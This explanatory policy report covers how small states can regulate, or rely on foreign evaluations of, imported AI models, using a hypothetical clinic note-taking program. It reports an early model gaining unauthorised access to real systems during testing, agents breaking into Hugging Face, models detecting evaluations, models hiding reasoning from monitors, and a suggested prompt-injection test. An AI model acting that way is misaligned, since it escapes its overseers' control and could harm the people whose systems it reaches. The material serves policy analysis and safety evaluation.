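Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexual images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and to xAI, Grok's American developer, on 3 and 8 January. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images, which the regulator considered inadequate. On 9 January X limited most image generation to paying customers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January.

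The blocks were easy to get around. Internet providers blocked Grok's website, but people could still use the chatbot inside X, which neither country had blocked, or reach the site through a VPN, which routes traffic through another country.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X confirmed the new safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February after X made a written commitment, and said it would block Grok again if the problem returned. Reporters who tested Grok that week still got it to produce some sexualised images of people who had not consented.

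The two governments were not solely responsible for these changes. Britain's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Indonesia, with about 285 million people, is also a market any consumer company would want to keep. In 2022 it blocked PayPal and the games store Steam for failing to register with the government, and both registered within days.

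A small state can issue a blocking order just as easily. Two companies supply most internet connections in the Maldives, so the order might take only two letters. But the supplier would lose much less, and local users with harmless purposes would lose the service too. The block also wouldn't stop a clinic program that contacts Grok from a vendor's server abroad, or an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

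### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 mainly because of how it handled data. Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind the app what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek later became more cooperative, at least with Italy's competition authority. That authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that the model can invent facts.

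In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app. The privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, published a Korean privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April. The representative probably helped by giving the regulator someone to negotiate with.

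On 4 February 2025, the head of Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices and prevent their use, citing the app's extensive data collection and a foreign government's power to demand that data. Taiwan imposed a similar ban on public bodies. Neither order set conditions for DeepSeek to meet, so a change in the company's policies would not automatically lift the bans.

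Banning an AI service from government devices is well within a small state's powers, since the government is giving orders to its own staff. But a ban that names an app may leave the same model in use inside another vendor's product. A government worried about data going abroad may accept a copy of the model that runs offline, but one worried about the model's behaviour has to ask its vendors which models they use.

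### When a supplier would leave

Every condition costs the supplier something, and the supplier can leave instead of paying. In the simplest model, it stays if

m × R > C

where m is its profit margin, R is its local revenue and C is the fixed cost of complying. Suppose 10% of people pay $240 a year for a chatbot, the margin is 50% and compliance costs $2 million a year.

| Market | Local revenue | Profit before compliance | Result |
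|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | $24 million | $12 million | Supplier stays |
| 100,000 people | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | Supplier leaves |
| Five states of 100,000, each with its own rule | $2.4 million each | $1.2 million each | Supplier leaves all five |
| Five states of 100,000 with one shared rule | $12 million | $6 million | Supplier stays |

If 10% of the population pays for the service, the supplier breaks even in a country of about 167,000 people. It would stay in Iceland, which has about 390,000 people, and leave the Cayman Islands. But 10% is a generous assumption. At 2%, the break-even population rises to 833,000, and the supplier would leave Iceland too.

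C varies even more. It may be close to zero if a supplier already does the same thing for a larger market. A law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq says many international businesses comply with a fairly strict standard everywhere and adjust it locally. In 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, Frederico Costa, the head of AI policy for Asia at Amazon Web Services, says the largest cost often comes from differences between countries' rules rather than from any one rule. Amazon has an interest in fewer rules, but the cost of these differences is also why the shared rule in the table works.

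A supplier may also stay in the market and ignore the rule. The state then has to threaten a loss greater than the cost of complying. A block would cost the supplier m × R, so a state of 100,000 people can threaten it with a loss of only $1.2 million a year, even if the statute allows a larger fine.

#### How the model fits real cases

OpenAI's dispute with Italy in 2023 fits the model well. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy at the end of March, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes cost little compared with losing a market of 59 million people.

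In 2024 Meta withheld the versions of its open-weight Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, even though the EU has 450 million people. Meta gave the weights away, so it earned almost nothing from supplying them to the EU, and even a modest legal risk could outweigh that revenue. A small importer should therefore expect conditions on free models to drive their developers away sooner than conditions on paid ones. Meta could do little to enforce its decision beyond forbidding use in its licence, because anyone in Europe could still obtain a copy.

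The formula fits worst for Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini. In May 2023 Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories, but not to the EU or Canada. The EU got it that July, after Google had answered questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Canadians waited until February 2024, though Canada has 40 million people and its privacy law was less demanding than the EU's. Google was then fighting a Canadian law that would make it pay news publishers. A company may give up profit in one country to discourage others from copying a law, and the formula does not include that motive. Meta did much the same when it stopped showing news in Canada in August 2023.

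All these markets are large. There seems to be no clear case of a frontier developer leaving a small country because of an AI law, perhaps because few small countries have passed one that costs developers anything. Developers offer their chatbots in some very small states, such as Tuvalu, where complying with local law costs them almost nothing.

### Whether small states inherit EU protections

A small country outside Europe might hope to benefit from the EU's safeguards without setting its own conditions, because developers may prefer to supply one version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes the EU as setting ambitious product standards and thereby raising standards in other markets.

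Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that EU rules will spread to other countries as well for AI as they did for privacy. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, and keeping a weaker version for other countries made no economic sense. With AI, the model is the expensive part, and suppliers can use the same one everywhere while cheaply varying the paperwork by market. A hospital in Lisbon might get a full risk assessment, while a hospital in Malé using the same model gets only a page of marketing.

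M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, disagrees. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, agree to put safety measures in the model itself. Iradukunda argues that building a different model for each market would cost too much, so these measures reach everyone who uses the model.

Each of the two arguments is right about some safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about nerve agents, it will refuse them in the Maldives too. But the supplier can set the separate filters around a hosted model country by country, as X did when it promised to block certain images only where they were illegal. Tests before release also help users everywhere if the developer acts on the results, though it could launch in the Maldives before it has finished the tests for Europe.

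Some EU protections do not apply outside the EU. A patient in Malé, for example, has no EU office to complain to. The Code also covers only developers that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer signed at the time. Importers are therefore likely to benefit least when they use the Chinese open-weight models that they know least about.

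Countries could also copy the EU's law, but few have. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that EU paperwork will spread if using it everywhere costs a developer less than preparing separate reports for each country. Christoph thinks this applies most directly to countries that import AI, and suggests that a small state can encourage it by accepting the EU documents instead of designing its own form, since the supplier then has to do little more than send an email.

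### Leicht's case against regulating developers from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI developers should stop trying to control how foreign developers build their models. Leicht, who writes about AI policy for such countries, addresses AI safety advocates, but most of the argument also applies to governments.

Leicht's argument starts with the EU, the strongest regulator of this kind. The AI Act is unpopular, and the EU has delayed it repeatedly. If a duty became truly burdensome, Leicht expects the developer would enlist the US government to escape it. Rules like the GDPR succeeded partly because officials drafted them before politicians took much notice, and companies had adapted by the time opposition grew. AI rules no longer have that advantage, because American officials watch for foreign rules on their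 companies and European governments fear retaliation. A country that uses its influence to regulate developers also has less left for its own interests. Leicht wants governments to prepare for misuse and economic disruption at home, and to bargain for secure access to frontier models, as *Import Imperatives* proposes.

Leicht argues that setting a condition of sale is no different in practice from trying to control development if a developer can meet the condition only by changing how it trains its models. The argument holds for a rule requiring, say, a particular method of safety training. But X changed what Grok would do with photographs, and DeepSeek changed where it sent users' prompts, and neither had to build a new model.

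Schwab and colleagues think the published record cannot yet settle the matter. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they mapped had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, so governments have hardly tried the approach Leicht rejects. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but argues that they can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) observes that fine-tuning blurs the line between developers and deployers. A local company that fine-tunes a model is in a sense a developer, and the state can regulate it without seeking US approval.

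Leicht's advice is meant for countries with more influence than most small importers. Oladimeji, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, objects that it assumes functioning institutions and technical capacity like those of Canada or Britain. The case against trying to steer developers is even stronger for the Maldives, but the alternative, preparing for misuse, is also harder there because it too requires specialists. A very small state can still ask foreign suppliers for a contact, an existing document or a change to a local filter, but it is unlikely to get them to train their models differently.

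### What trade agreements allow

#### Source code and local offices

New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia belong to the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries. Article 14.17 bars members from demanding the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member as a condition of selling or using it. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to hand over code in a commercial contract, and governments can still require changes to code so that a product complies with the law. The United States is not a member, so the article protects an American developer's software only if a company in a member country owns it.

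The CPTPP's source code clause is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a regulator does not need source code to obtain test results or put its own questions to a model. The agreement does not define "source code", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model's weights. Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms, but it expressly lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation. A small country negotiating a new agreement should ask for that exception.

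Article 10.6 of the CPTPP may matter more. It generally prevents a member from requiring a foreign service company to open an office in the country before serving customers there. It probably allows a member to require a local agent but not a subsidiary.

#### Bans on services

Countries have also promised at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open particular services to foreign suppliers. Antigua and Barbuda, with under 100,000 people, used such a promise to challenge American restrictions on online gambling. In 2005, WTO judges agreed that banning a service a country has promised to admit amounts to a quota of zero. A nationwide block on a foreign chatbot could therefore break a similar promise.

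Governments may still restrict services to protect public morals, health or privacy if the restriction is necessary and does not discriminate arbitrarily. A temporary block over sexual images, imposed after two warnings and lifted once the company acted, would be fairly easy to defend. A ban on every model from one country would need a stronger justification, most likely national security. Government purchasing usually falls under separate rules, and the CPTPP's digital chapter excludes it, so the contract clauses for the triage assistant would raise few problems.

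Antigua's victory also shows that a small state can gain little from winning a ruling. The WTO allowed it to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but the dispute was still unsettled 20 years after the ruling.

#### American deals and threats

Recent American trade deals go further. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services or demand source code as a condition of doing business. It also promised to consult the United States before signing any digital trade agreement that would threaten essential American interests. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months later, before the agreement had taken effect. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way.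 That promise may be one reason for its gentle start with the AI Basic Act.

The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind many of these deals in February 2026, which weakened the incentive to keep them. But the US government has other ways to apply pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American technology companies. Canada had already cancelled its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. New Zealand had dropped plans for a similar tax the month before.

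A very small country's rules may escape notice, but they could still anger the United States if a larger neighbour copied them. The safest rule applies equally to American, Chinese and local suppliers.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for many states to set conditions together. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country enforced minimum safety standards on its AI companies. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, so national regulators would still deal with developers and protect their trade secrets. Member states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

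States often sign an agreement and then leave others to punish violators. The proposal would discourage this by certifying a country only if its laws already barred imports from uncertified countries. A member that failed to punish a violator would risk its own access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the scheme and admit others later. The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff, which would suit the Maldives well.

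No such organisation exists. If the United States and China both stayed out, the first members would have to give up nearly all frontier AI, and the exit model suggests that neither country would join to keep access to a few small markets. The import ban would also be hard to apply because almost any product may depend on AI somewhere in its supply chain. The congressional committees that investigated Chinese models could not reliably trace them even inside American software.

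Small countries have also been subject to schemes like this. The proposal is based partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those that fall short. Iceland was on the list from 2019 to 2020, and the Cayman Islands from 2021 to 2023. A small importer that joined an AI version could expect inspectors to examine its own regulators as well as those of the countries that build the models.

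## Relying on tests done in other countries

A country that cannot make a foreign developer test its model can still use tests that others have done. Medicines regulators have worked this way for years, and in July 2026 New Zealand opened a route to approve some medicines based almost entirely on other countries' decisions.

### How small regulators approve medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends the regulator a file that can run to thousands of pages. Large regulators have the chemists, doctors and statisticians to review it, but small ones have fewer, and their staff would mostly repeat work that regulators abroad have just finished.

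Sillo (2024), of the World Health Organization (WHO), defines regulatory reliance as taking another regulator's assessment into account and giving it significant weight. The relying regulator still makes the decision and is accountable for it. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use each other's output whenever possible and to focus their own staff on work that can't be done abroad, such as monitoring side effects in local patients.

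New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, has two routes that rely on foreign regulators. On the older one, it works from a single recognised regulator's assessment. Medsafe's *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement* puts the average time on this route at 116 working days in 2024/25, compared with 216 for a full evaluation. David Seymour said in August 2025 that about half of medicines take the shorter route, according to Scoop's *Medsafe Consents Improve Year On Year, Again*. Medicines already approved abroad may be less troublesome, so reliance may not explain the whole difference. The figures also measure only speed, not whether Medsafe misses more problems when it relies on another regulator.

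The newer route, called verification, opened when the Ministry of Health's *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) rules took effect on 3 July. Medsafe must decide within 30 working days of accepting an application. The applicant needs full approvals from two of seven recognised regulators, those of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Singapore, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Medsafe's *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) adds further conditions:

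- The medicine must be identical in all material respects to the one approved abroad.
- Both approvals must be no more than four years old.
- Each foreign regulator must have done a full evaluation. An approval that itself relied on another country's approval does not count.
- No recognised regulator may have rejected or withdrawn the medicine over its quality, safety or effectiveness.
- The medicine must not need a separate look at New Zealand conditions. This excludes blood products, gene therapies and new medicines meant only for children or pregnant people, among others.

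Medsafe then does little more than check that the product is the same and meets New Zealand law, but it can still refuse. While the law was still a bill, the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, called for automatic approval instead and complained that the route would cover only a limited subset of medicines. The coalition parties had promised approval within 30 days of the second overseas approval, but the time limit runs from the day Medsafe accepts an application. Applicants get 30 working days to answer Medsafe's questions. Medsafe had proposed 20, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The route has been open for only five months, so the older route provides better evidence that reliance saves time.

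### A procedure for AI models

A health ministry could treat an imported AI model in much the same way.

1. Choose recognised evaluators, and say which subjects the ministry trusts each one on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) suggests two tests, expertise in assessing frontier models and independence from the company. Two evaluations count as two only if each evaluator examined the evidence for itself.
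2. Confirm that the version the evaluators tested is the version the vendor supplies, including any fine-tuning.
3. List what nobody has tested.
4. Test the items on that list that matter for the intended use.
5. Decide, in the ministry's own name, and write down the conditions. Where two evaluators disagree, start from the less favourable result. Medsafe does something similar when two regulators approve slightly different wording, and generally adopts the more restrictive one.
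6. Reopen the decision when the model changes or someone reports a relevant fault.

Only the fourth step needs testing in the importing country. A careful official with no technical training could do most of the others, with some help reading the reports.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

Suppose that in late August 2026 a vendor offers a ministry a program built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for writing notes in its clinics. The ministry and vendor are invented, but the outside evidence about the model is real.

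The ministry recognises METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, for questions about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage, or secretly tamper with, the work or systems of an organisation using it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have helped in places. METR had read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

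The vendor states in writing which dated version of Opus 4.6 it uses and says it has not fine-tuned the model. The ministry cannot check either statement, so it puts both in the contract. It then writes down what it knows.

| Question | Evidence from abroad | Left for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Might the model secretly tamper with systems? | METR's review of Anthropic's report | Give the program no access to email or other systems |
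| Could someone use it to attack a hospital? | CAISI and UK AISI used it as a yardstick for short cyber tasks | Make sure only the note-writing program can reach it |
| Does it invent text in medical notes? | None for this program | Test it |
| Does it work in the second language? | None | Test it separately |
| Does the vendor meet local privacy law? | None | Read the contracts |

Doctors compare 300 notes in each language with recordings of the consultations, which takes 50 hours per language at ten minutes a note. If they find no invented text, the ministry can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of notes in each language contain any. It then approves the program for one year, for drafting only, on condition that a doctor reads every draft.

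On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real systems that January, while Anthropic was testing its hacking skills. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, so METR could not have taken it into account in March.

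The ministry therefore reopens its decision, but the approval stands because the note-writing program only returns text. A hospital that let the same model maintain its computer network would have good reason to suspend that use until it knew more. Developers often give outside testers an early version of a model and then keep training it, so the ministry should also ask how much the tested version differed from the one it is buying. It should ask this about favorable results too.

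### A finding is not an approval

A medicines regulator approves a drug after judging that its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, and the company usually cannot sell the drug without that approval. AI evaluators mostly report what they measured and leave the decision to someone else. The UK government described UK AISI's first report on trends across frontier models as data for decision makers, with no policy recommendations. The testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, so a ministry that treated this as grounds for rejection would have to reject all of them.

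METR came closer to giving a verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the models' training or on Anthropic's safeguards, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

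The reasons for a low-risk rating matter to anyone relying on it. A rating based on effective safeguards may also hold for the model's successor, but one based on limited capability stops applying when a more capable model arrives. A ministry that noted only the word "low" would miss this difference. It would also be relying on a judgement about catastrophic risk, which has no bearing on whether the model gets a child's medicine dose right.

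Medicines also stay the same for years, whereas a supplier may replace an AI model several times a year. If a supplier changed its model four times a year and the ministry took thirty working days, or six weeks, to review each change, the ministry would be reviewing that one product for nearly half the year. A small state can keep up only by reserving full reviews for high-risk uses. For other uses, it can rerun a saved set of local tests and investigate any result that has worsened.

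Test conditions also vary more for AI models than for pills. Evaluators normally run cybersecurity tests without a released model's safeguards, and the clinic's version may have tools that the tested one lacked. Anthropic has warned that scores can also depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answers are arranged, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

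### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Medicines regulators rarely run their own clinical trials and mostly assess the manufacturer's data. METR likewise reviewed a report that Anthropic had written. But a medicines regulator can demand the underlying data and refuse approval if the company withholds them. Jurkovic and colleagues, who did the review, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote, though it removed nothing. The internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

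METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. But it also saw more that it could not publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Readers abroad can see that METR and Anthropic may disagree, but they cannot work out who is right.

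#### Assessors inside the companies

In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff members company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

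OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes a program with four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

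Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme is much narrower than that. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

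Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

Importers get these assessments free, and the assessments cover work inside AI companies that no importing state could inspect for itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, and an assessor inside the company might notice such a problem before it affected anyone else. But the assessors will not test the product that a clinic buys. An official with an hour to read one of their reports should probably start with the section on what the assessors could not see.

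### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike medicines, increasingly seem able to detect that they are being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, the rate ranged from 57% to nearly 84% of attempts on one test, and from about 5% to 24% in real use of OpenAI's coding tool, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A model that writes this does not necessarily behave differently as a result, and a model may recognize a test without writing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

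One response is to monitor models in use instead of relying on tests before release. Companies often have a second AI model read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this is getting harder because recent models can solve more difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

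More information can even make a monitor worse. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame points out that OpenAI did not say how many records this comparison used or why the monitor did worse. Convincing explanations in the reasoning may have misled it. OpenAI had also asked the British testers to temporarily use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare with others.

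An importer cannot fix any of this, but it can avoid depending on it. A ministry should not accept a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of why it made a recommendation. If the model behaves differently outside the test, limits on what the program can access still help, and so does having a doctor check the draft against the patient. Local tests that use ordinary recorded consultations also have an advantage, because they resemble normal work much more than a laboratory's trick questions do.

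### What American testing gives foreign users

The US government tests frontier models before release under an executive order of June 2026. Foreign users benefit without doing anything. If the testers find that a model will help someone design a biological weapon and the developer retrains it, customers in Reykjavik get the retrained model too.

Importing countries have no claim on the testing itself, however. An executive order directs American officials, and such orders usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The health ministry in Malé cannot insist on a test in Dhivehi or demand an unpublished result. It also should not treat a model's release as an American guarantee, since a government looking for threats to its own security may not test how the model handles medical notes.

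How far a ministry can rely on another government's tests depends largely on what that government publishes. A ministry learns very little from a bare statement that the government tested a model. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, stating which abilities they had tested and how. With a report like that, a ministry can at least carry out the second and third steps of the procedure.

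Testing can also work against importers, because officials in Washington learn from it which models are the most powerful and may prefer to keep those in the country. Since the access suspension of June 2026, a small state cannot treat that as a remote possibility.

### What the EU makes public

The EU produces more paperwork than the United States, but most of it is confidential. The AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including developers of open-source models and companies that refused to sign the Code of Practice. An importer can learn from a summary roughly where the text came from, but seldom how much of it was in Icelandic.

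The Code adds three main sets of documents:

| Document | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, covering matters such as design, training and intended uses | EU's AI Office on request; parts go to companies that build on the model | Nothing required; the Code encourages developers to consider publishing |
| Safety and security framework, which sets out how the developer manages the gravest risks | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce those risks |
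| Model report, with the risk assessment and test results for a particular model | AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |

The last two apply only to models that may pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Developers can leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Under the Code, outside evaluators should generally also test these models, but developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

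A vendor may be able to get more information from a developer than a government can. Developers who sign the Code agree to tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits, and to answer further requests within 14 days in normal circumstances. A ministry can ask its vendor to obtain this information and pass on whatever confidentiality allows. A vendor that sells only in New Zealand probably cannot insist on it under EU law, but the developer will already have written the document that contains it.

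### Whose priorities reliance imports

Evaluators abroad decide what to test with their own governments and funders in mind. If a small country's few specialists spend their time reading foreign reports, they adopt those evaluators' priorities.

Supporters of relying on foreign tests usually reply that the alternative is no testing at all. This is clearly true for sabotage evaluations and simulated attacks on company networks. A regulator with three staff will never run these tests but can read a report on them in a day.

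The reply is much weaker for tests that the country had the resources to run itself. In the Opus 4.6 example, the foreign evidence was strongest on the questions that mattered least to the clinics. Testing the two that mattered most, invented text and the second language, took 100 hours of doctors' time. A ministry that skipped this testing because METR had already reviewed the model would be worse off than one that ran the tests without knowing about METR's review. New Zealand's medicines rules guard against this mistake by excluding products whose risks depend on local conditions. An AI ministry would need a similar exclusion for language, local law and local patients, which would apply to far more products.

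A country can also recognise evaluators from several places, which reduces the influence of any one state's priorities. These can include evaluators from small countries. Singapore has about six million people, and its medicines regulator is on New Zealand's list of seven, alongside the American and European ones.

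## Testing at home and sharing the cost

METR, which is based in Berkeley, can tell a ministry something about sabotage, but it will not check whether a note-writing program understands the ministry's second language. A team of three to ten people in the importing country can do that. The team needs people who know the language and the public service in question, a free testing tool, and enough knowledge of statistics to avoid claiming more than its results support.

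### What a small team can test

The team can write questions in a local language as people speak it, including slang and sentences that switch to English partway through. Translating an English test is a poor substitute. Vij and colleagues found that some translated prompts kept their English names, which mixed two languages in one question, while others required knowledge of Japanese media figures.

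Local law and public services are just as suitable for testing at home. A model's training data probably covers Australian tenancies far more than New Zealand ones, so a tenant in Wellington may get an answer that applies in Sydney. Staff at a tenancy or benefits helpline know what people ask and what the right answers are. They could write 200 questions in a week or so and mark each of the model's answers as right, wrong or declined. Each answer in the answer key needs a date, since a benefit rate may change with the next budget.

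The team should test the finished product as well as the model. A good model can still fail if the program around it is faulty, for example if the program's search function retrieves a regulation that parliament repealed last year. The model's developer cannot find that fault because it has never seen the program. The team can also plant an instruction in a fake referral letter and see whether the program follows it. This test takes an afternoon and little hacking skill.

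After an update, the team reruns its saved questions. A supplier that knows the questions can tune its product to pass, so the team should keep some of them secret. But if the supplier hosts the model, its servers receive every question the team runs. The contract can forbid the supplier from training on the questions, and the team can replace a quarter of them each year.

### What to leave to larger evaluators

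A small team should not try to test whether a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company, because it lacks what those tests require.

A small ministry lacks the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would really help an attacker, because governments classify that knowledge and laboratories guard it. If the ministry did write a test for such answers, it would also hold a dangerous document.

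A small importing economy lacks the access needed to test a model's underlying capabilities. Developers give a few evaluators versions of a model without the usual filters, and sometimes without trained refusals. A customer with an ordinary account mostly measures the safeguards, because a model that refuses to describe an attack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry one out. Open weights remove this barrier but not the other barriers to testing at home.

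A small country also lacks money for computing. In a test, an AI agent may work for many hours on a simulated company network that specialists have to build, and the evaluator has to repeat the attempt several times because results vary. Instead of running such tests itself, the country can use the findings of foreign evaluators it recognises.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of consultations. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that sees no failures wants to know the largest p that would still produce such a clean run one time in 20, so it solves

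(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 6% after 50 tests without a failure, about 1% after 300 and about 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%.

This limit holds only if the tests are independent. A team might take 60 consultations and reword each one five times to get 300 tests. If the program usually passes or fails all five versions together, the team has learned little more than it would from 60 tests, and the limit is nearer 5% than 1%. The sample also has to resemble the work. Recordings from one clinic in the capital are weak evidence about a rural clinic where patients speak differently. And the team must choose n in advance. If it repairs the program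 after each failure, restarts the count, and stops once it has a long enough run of passes, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

#### Comparing two versions

Finding out whether an update has made a program worse takes many more tests, because the team is uncertain about both versions. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tests for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

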